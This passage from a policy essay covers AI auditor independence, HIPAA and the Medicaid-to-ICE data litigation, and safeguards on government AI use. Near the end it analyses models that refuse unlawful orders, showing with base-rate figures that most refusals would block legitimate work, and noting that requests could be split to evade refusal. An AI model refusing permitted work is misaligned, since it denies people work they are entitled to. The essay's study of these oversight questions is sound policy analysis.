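Schellman and A-LIGN both have a commercial interest in the rules they propose. Schellman sells AI assessments, and A-LIGN calls itself the number one issuer of SOC 2 reports. Strict qualifications could keep out cheaper rivals, including small nonprofits that know a lot about AI but little about accounting. Their proposals are still sensible, because even a completely independent auditor is no use if it is incompetent. But an auditor that is qualified and discloses its conflict of interest still has that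 conflict, because it wants to keep its client.

Qualifications for AI auditors will be difficult to write. Bramwell (2026), in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, says the Illinois law requires an audit from a profession that doesn't exist. Desai says AI audits need both technical experts, who understand how models behave and how people attack them, and assurance professionals, who know how to examine controls and evidence. Neither group is automatically qualified to do the other's job.

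Many of the technical experts already work for the developers. One large AI company told the federal government that the concentration of talent in private labs reduces the capacity for independent evaluation, according to NTIA's *Ecosystem Requirements*. A former OpenAI engineer may understand the company's AI agents better than any accountant but still own its shares. An auditing firm could make selling the shares a condition of hiring, but the engineer might still have friends at OpenAI or hope to return.

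Nondisclosure agreements can also stop outside testers from telling the public what they found. A developer needs to protect its trade secrets, but it shouldn't be able to use an agreement to hide a dangerous result from a regulator.

| | Who may audit? | Who chooses and pays? | What protects the auditor's independence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | An "independent" auditor or evaluator, with no definition | The developer | Nothing specific |
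| Illinois's SB 315 | An auditor with access to experts in frontier-model safety | The developer | No financial interest in the developer, and no payment that depends on the result |
| California's SB 813 | An IVO that meets rules the state has yet to write | The company under audit, if it wants an audit | Market-rate pay that can't depend on the result, and annual reports to the state |
| June 2026 federal draft | An auditor with a federal license | The developer | Federal conflict-of-interest rules, and possible loss of the license |
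| Gujarat's reformed audits | An approved environmental auditor | The experimenters assigned it at random and paid it from a central fund | A fixed fee, rechecks and, in the second year, pay for accuracy |

The bans in Illinois and California on paying for a particular result stop only the crudest kind of corruption. A developer can still pay the full fee for an unfavorable report and then hire a different auditor the next year. In the earlier example, the auditor's $2 million depended on being rehired, and neither ban would remove that dependence.

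The federal draft would do more, because an auditor could lose its license and with it every client that needed a licensed audit. But officials would first have to discover that an audit was bad. Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, calls the FRONTIER Act, the draft's successor, a meaningful step but says it needs truly independent verification and records made at the time of the events. Such records would also make rechecks easier. If a developer keeps the original logs of an agent's behavior, a second auditor can study them months later, even after the model has changed.

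### How to try assigned auditors

The best evidence supports assigning auditors at random, paying them centrally and rechecking their work. Governments could try these measures on AI without first imposing them on everyone. A fee on developers, like the fees in New York and Illinois, could fund them.

Connecticut's IVO pilot would be a good place to start. The state could let half of the companies that apply for certification choose their IVO and assign IVOs to the rest by lottery, paying those IVOs from a common fund. Officials would then recheck a fifth of the audits in each group. The legislature might have to amend the law first, and companies might not volunteer if they couldn't choose their auditor. The state could attract them with a somewhat larger legal benefit for entering the lottery, as long as both groups received it.

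A government could divide the audits into two groups, since the five leading frontier developers are too few to divide the way the researchers divided factories. For example, each developer might need 12 audits, covering things like the containment of agents, the protection of model weights and the model's refusal to help with weapons, for a total of 60. A lottery would give 30 to auditors that the developers choose and 30 to auditors that the government assigns. Federal testers would then repeat all 60 without knowing who did the original work.

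Suppose the testers find serious faults in 15 systems in each group. If the auditors chosen by developers had reported 5 of their 15 faulty systems and the assigned auditors 12 of theirs, the difference would be hard to explain by chance, and Congress would have good grounds to stop developers from choosing their auditors. If both sets of auditors had reported 12, licensing and rechecks might be enough.

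A result that showed no difference would be less convincing, because the chosen auditors would know that someone was going to repeat their work and might be stricter during the experiment than afterward. Congress could continue rechecking a random share of audits after the experiment to see whether they became less strict.

Developers could reasonably object to a permanent lottery because an assigned auditor might need months to understand their systems and could later work for a competitor. Three-year assignments would give auditors time to learn the systems, and a ban on working for a rival soon afterward would help protect secrets. Both rules would be harder to apply if only a few firms were qualified.

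The government would also have to decide which auditors enter the lottery, and it could exclude those it disliked. Published qualifications and a right to appeal would limit that power. Once the list was complete, neither the developer nor an official could choose the auditor for a particular case.

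## Whether compliance rules restrain the government itself

An honest audit can show that a hospital protects its patients' records from thieves, but not that the records are safe from the government, because HIPAA lets the hospital give many of them to officials. AI rules could have the same gap if they regulate developers closely but don't cover the government agencies that use the models.

### What a hospital may disclose

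Bricker Graydon's *HIPAA Privacy Regulations*, a law firm's annotated copy of the Privacy Rule, includes HHS's explanation that a hospital can choose whether to make disclosures the rule permits for public purposes. HHS added that the rule does not authorize a hospital to refuse a disclosure that another law requires. HIPAA itself requires disclosure only to patients who ask for their own records and to HHS when it checks compliance. So a hospital can refuse a disclosure to the police that HIPAA permits if no other law requires it.

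Police don't always need a judge's approval to get patient information from a hospital. *Uses and disclosures for which an authorization or opportunity to agree* (2026), in eCFR, the online edition of the federal regulations, allows a hospital to respond to a warrant or court order, but also to an administrative subpoena, which an agency can issue by itself. If officers are only trying to identify or find someone, such as a suspect or a missing person, the hospital may answer a simple request.

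| What officials want | What HIPAA requires | Must a judge approve? |
|---|---|---|
| Medical records for an investigation | A warrant, court order or grand jury subpoena, or an agency's own legal demand for specific, relevant information that it couldn't replace with anonymous data | Only for a warrant or court order |
| Help identifying or finding a suspect, fugitive, witness or missing person | A request; the hospital may give basic details such as name, address and Social Security number, but not DNA or dental records | No |
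| Records for an audit of a public health program | Legal authority to oversee the program | No |
| Records for intelligence or national-security work | An authorized federal official doing work that national-security law allows | No |

The national-security clause is the loosest. It doesn't limit which parts of a record a hospital may disclose, and it doesn't require the official to name a suspect. By contrast, a clause on background checks for gun buyers, reproduced by Bricker Graydon, bars the disclosure of any diagnosis. Patients can ask a hospital for a list of certain disclosures from the past six years, but the hospital can leave out those made for national security.

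Other laws sometimes require more than HIPAA does. In *Ferguson v. City of Charleston* (2001), the Supreme Court held that a public hospital could not test pregnant women for cocaine without their consent to gather evidence for the police. Under a separate federal statute, prosecutors generally need a court order or the patient's consent to use records of drug or alcohol treatment against the patient. Congress did not extend that protection to all medical records, though it could have.

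### The rule on reproductive-health records

In 2024, HHS also tried to protect records of reproductive care. After the Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to abortion in 2022, some patients who traveled to another state for an abortion feared that prosecutors at home would get their records. The new rule barred hospitals and insurers from disclosing records to help anyone investigate or punish people over reproductive care that was lawful where it took place. Officials who requested records that might concern reproductive care had to sign a statement that they didn't want them for a purpose the rule prohibited.

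Suppose Texas police asked an Illinois clinic for the records of a Texan who had a legal abortion there. Under the older Privacy Rule, the clinic could hand over the records if the request met the law-enforcement conditions, but the 2024 rule required it to refuse.

Carmen Purl, a Texas doctor, sued HHS, and on June 18, 2025, Judge Matthew Kacsmaryk struck down most of the rule nationwide. He held that it interfered with state laws on child abuse and public health that HIPAA expressly preserves, and that Congress had not authorized HHS to create special protections for politically contested care. The Trump administration didn't appeal. In August 2026, the eCFR website still showed some of the rule's clauses, so a clinic that relied on it could think it had a protection that no longer existed.

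The Illinois clinic can still refuse a request that no law requires it to answer. Illinois also has a "shield" law, which makes it harder for other states to enforce their demands through Illinois courts. But a shield law can't stop a federal investigation. In July 2025, the Justice Department announced more than 20 subpoenas to doctors and clinics that provide gender-transition care to minors. Boston Children's Hospital challenged its subpoena, and that September a federal judge threw it out, finding that the department had issued it for an improper purpose. The hospital's refusal protected its patients only because it was willing to fight in court and a judge agreed with it.

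### The transfer of Medicaid data

The largest recent test of these limits involves Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people with low incomes. Immigrants living in the country illegally can't enroll in regular federal Medicaid, but the program pays for their emergency care. For years, Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) had a public policy of not using Medicaid data to find people to deport.

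In June 2025, HHS gave the Department of Homeland Security, which includes ICE, personal data on millions of Medicaid enrollees from a handful of states. A July agreement gave the department daily access to the personal data of all 77 million enrollees, including home addresses and Social Security numbers, according to The Independent's *After judge's ruling, HHS authorized to resume sharing some Medicaid data*. The government announced neither arrangement, and the states learned about the sharing from an Associated Press report.

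A group of states led by California sued on July 1, claiming that the sharing violated HIPAA, other privacy laws, the Constitution and the Administrative Procedure Act, which forbids arbitrary agency decisions. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *State of California v. U.S. Department of Health and Human Services* records that the July agreement followed objections from inside the agency, which evidently didn't stop the transfer.

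Judge Vince Chhabria sided with the states on August 12, but not because of HIPAA. In his *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025), he wrote that ICE appeared to have "unfettered access" to information about every Medicaid patient, including citizens. He saw nothing categorically unlawful about immigration officials getting data from other agencies, but he objected that the agencies had not considered the damage to Medicaid, or whether ICE could manage with addresses alone, before reversing a policy that patients relied on. He blocked the use of data from 20 states until the agencies had made a reasoned decision.

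The agencies then explained their new policies in memos, which the states also challenged. On December 29, in a second order, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California rejected the states' argument that HIPAA bars disclosing basic information about people in the country illegally. Judge Chhabria held that the Privacy Rule permits disclosures for law enforcement, including immigration enforcement, and that other statutes require this disclosure. Under one of them, information about the identity and location of noncitizens in any federal agency's records "shall be made available" on request.

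From January 5, 2026, HHS could therefore share a person's address, phone number, date of birth, Medicaid number, and citizenship and immigration status. For the plaintiff states, which now numbered 22, Chhabria kept the ban on sharing anything else, including medical records and data about citizens or lawful residents. If HHS couldn't separate the permitted data from the rest, it couldn't share any of it. The other 28 states had not sued, so the order did not limit the sharing of their data (Vollers, 2026, *ICE Is Using Medicaid Data to Find Out Where Immigrants Live*).

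HHS broke the order almost immediately. On January 7, it sent ICE a dataset covering millions of people, including some who were in the country legally. Another dataset, about refugees in Minnesota, included American citizens. ICE passed the January 7 data to Palantir, a data-analysis company, according to NHPR's *ICE shared Medicaid data it wasn't supposed to have with Palantir* (2026). Palantir's ELITE app shows ICE agents the addresses of people they may deport. It reportedly draws on Medicaid data and gives each address a "confidence score" (Fortune, 2026). Palantir says it has purged the January 7 data.

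In March, the states asked Chhabria to enforce his order. At a hearing on April 30, the government agreed to stop using the 22 states' data for immigration enforcement until he clarified the limits (Adlin, 2026, *Gov't Pauses Medicaid Data Use For ICE Amid Injunction Fight*). Chhabria warned that the government couldn't use the data if it wasn't careful enough with it. In late May, he temporarily stopped the data sharing.

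In July, the Justice Department admitted that HHS had accidentally sent ICE the same dataset again. ICE deleted it, then searched more widely and found that half a dozen users still had the January copy. An ICE official told the court that it was technically difficult to promise that every version was gone, NHPR reported.

The government meanwhile asked for data on a broader group of immigrants, potentially everyone without permanent status. On September 3, Chhabria ruled that ICE could not have the data of people with valid visas, according to Becker's (*California judge limits ICE access to Medicaid data*). He was also skeptical about giving ICE the data of people with temporary permission to stay, such as those who came as children and are protected from deportation. He then ordered both sides to agree on the scope of his injunction, as Lotshaw (2026) reported in *Calif. Judge Seeks Clearer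 Limits On ICE Use Of Medicaid Data*.

The policy can cause harm even when ICE gets only what the order allows. A Chicago clinic told the court that a pregnant patient had delayed her first checkup until her third trimester because she feared that enrolling in Medicaid could get her husband deported. By then she had complications that earlier visits could have addressed, Vollers wrote.

### What restrained the government

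In the Medicaid case, it was mostly state governments and a federal judge who restrained the federal agencies. Their main legal tool was the Administrative Procedure Act, which required the agencies to explain their decisions. That requirement also limits what the states won, because the December order allows the injunction to end 14 days after the agencies issue a new policy explaining what else ICE needs and why. The states could challenge that policy too.

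HIPAA did little for these patients, partly because it was never meant to keep the government from enforcing other laws. The office that enforces HIPAA is also part of HHS, the department that shared the data. An AI regulator could have the same conflict of interest if it were part of a department that used AI for surveillance.

The government can fairly reply that it was following Congress's instructions. If elected legislators decided that immigration officials should have these addresses, a privacy rule written by an agency shouldn't override them. Opponents of the policy therefore need to persuade Congress to change the statute. But this reply doesn't excuse sending ICE citizens' data, which the court had forbidden.

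Congress has protected some information more strongly. Tax records have their own confidentiality statute, which makes it a felony for a federal employee to deliberately disclose them without authority. By January 2026, judges had blocked attempts to give immigration officials data about taxpayers and people who receive food aid.

A law can also restrain the government by forbidding a particular harm, whatever data officials used to cause it. In the fall of 2026, armed Homeland Security officers visited people's homes to question them about whether they had voted illegally as noncitizens. Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín found that the officers were relying on "flawed" data and that the operations probably violated the Voting Rights Act, which bans intimidating voters. Her October 21 order barred officers in nine states from targeting people they should reasonably suspect are citizens, or from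 relying on the data matches alone, according to KJZZ's *Federal judge restricts DHS field operations looking for noncitizen voters* (2026). An official had told her that staff manually reviewed the records before passing them on.

The election case is especially relevant to AI because a model could produce such a list much faster than people could check it. A law against voter intimidation would apply whether a clerk or a model made the list.

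### Exemptions for the state in AI law

The EU's AI Act exempts AI systems used exclusively for military, defense or national-security purposes, even by private contractors. If the police also use such a system to investigate ordinary crime, the act covers that use. The exemption is still very broad, because a government that wants to avoid the act has a strong say in what counts as national security.

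The act does restrain European police. They may use live facial recognition in public only for a few purposes, such as finding a missing person or preventing a terrorist attack, and they need approval from a judge or an independent authority. In an emergency they can start without approval, but they must request it within 24 hours and delete the results if they don't get it. The act also bans predicting that someone will commit a crime based solely on their profile or personality. But each country decides to what extent its public bodies can be fined, so a police force might not be fined for breaking these rules.

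In the United States, the main rules for federal agencies' use of AI come from the White House. An April 2025 memo from its budget office, M-25-21, requires agencies to test "high-impact" AI before using it, monitor it afterward and give people a way to appeal its decisions. The memo excludes national-security systems, and an agency's chief AI officer can waive the requirements in writing. A companion memo covers AI purchases. These rules could prevent a careless benefits agency from wrongly cutting off someone's payments, but a president can rewrite them without Congress.

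The Pentagon's own directive on autonomous weapons, revised in 2023, requires weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and requires senior officials to review many new systems. It doesn't ban weapons that choose their own targets, and the Pentagon can change it as easily as the White House can change its memos.

The frontier-AI laws in California, New York and Illinois don't limit what a police department does with a model it buys, because the department isn't a developer. Some other state laws bind public bodies directly. Texas bars its government agencies from using AI for social scoring, and Washington State generally requires a warrant before police can track someone with facial recognition. But states can't regulate federal agencies, so neither law binds ICE or the Pentagon.

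Only Congress could set limits for the whole federal government, and it has considered several. Senator Elissa Slotkin's AI Guardrails Act, from March 2026, would bar the Pentagon from using autonomous weapons to kill without human authorization and from using AI for mass surveillance of Americans. These limits resemble the two restrictions Anthropic refused to drop. An older bill, the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, would stop police and intelligence agencies from buying data they would otherwise need a warrant to get. The House passed it in 2024, but the Senate never voted on it.

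### Five possible safeguards

A developer's rules can't fill these gaps alone. The table compares five ways to restrain an agency that uses AI.

| Safeguard | What it needs | Evidence that it works |
|---|---|---|
| A statute that bans a use | A definition that covers data the government buys or already has, and people with a right to sue | Outside reviews of agencies' search logs find fewer banned searches |
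| A warrant | A judge who approves the AI analysis as well as the collection of the data | Judges reject or narrow some requests, and the logs show no searches without approval |
| A contract term | A supplier that can see how the agency uses its model and can afford to lose the sale | A supplier detects a violation and the agency stops |
| A model that refuses unlawful orders | Training the agency can't undo, and enough context to recognize an unlawful order | In blind tests, the model refuses unlawful orders and obeys similar lawful ones |
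| An independent inspector | Access to secret systems, and a job and budget the president can't take away | The inspector finds violations that testers have planted |

Statutes are the best starting point, but they are hard to write well. A ban on "mass surveillance" would leave officials arguing about how many people must be watched before it applies. A better law would prohibit specific conduct, such as combining Americans' location, health and financial records to build profiles of people not suspected of a crime.

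Warrants are a weak check on the government's use of AI because they traditionally control how the government gets information, and AI can reveal much more from information the government already has. ICE didn't need to search anyone's home for the Medicaid addresses, because another agency had them. Congress could require a judge's approval before officials use AI to combine several databases about one person. Officials would object that this could delay urgent investigations, so the law would need an emergency exception like the EU's 24-hour rule.

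Contract terms can work faster than a new law, but only while the agency has no more compliant supplier to turn to.

A model that refuses unlawful orders would act at the moment an official tried to misuse it, before a court could hear a case. But if unlawful orders were rare, most of the refusals could be wrong even with a very accurate model. Suppose officials give a model 100,000 orders, 100 of them unlawful, and it refuses 95% of the unlawful orders and 1% of the lawful ones. It would stop 95 abuses but also block 999 legitimate tasks. Only about 9% of its refusals would be correct, and officials would soon want a way to override it.

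They would have a reasonable case in an emergency. A sensible compromise would let a second official override the refusal and send a record to an inspector outside the agency. An inspector who reviewed all 1,094 refusals would find the 95 correct ones much more easily than by searching 100,000 orders. But an official could avoid a refusal by splitting an unlawful plan into harmless-looking requests. Developers would also need legal protection, since the D.C. Circuit has held that training a model to refuse certain tasks can make its supplier a supply-chain risk.

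Inspectors need protection too. In January 2025, President Trump fired about 17 federal inspectors general. A judge ruled that September that the firings were unlawful because Trump hadn't given Congress the notice and reasons the law requires, but she didn't reinstate the inspectors. The Government Accountability Office is harder for a president to control because it works for Congress and its head serves a 15-year term. It could inspect agencies' AI systems if Congress guaranteed it access, though it would have to go to court to stop a violation.

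All of these inspectors would need reliable records. In the Medicaid case, officials shared the dataset with Palantir over Microsoft Teams, and ICE later couldn't promise that it had found every copy. A law could instead require HHS to keep the data in its own system and let ICE look up one person at a time, if ICE gave a legal reason for each search. HHS could then reject a request for a citizen's address before anyone at ICE saw it, and the Government Accountability Office could check the search log to see whether HHS had rejected such requests.
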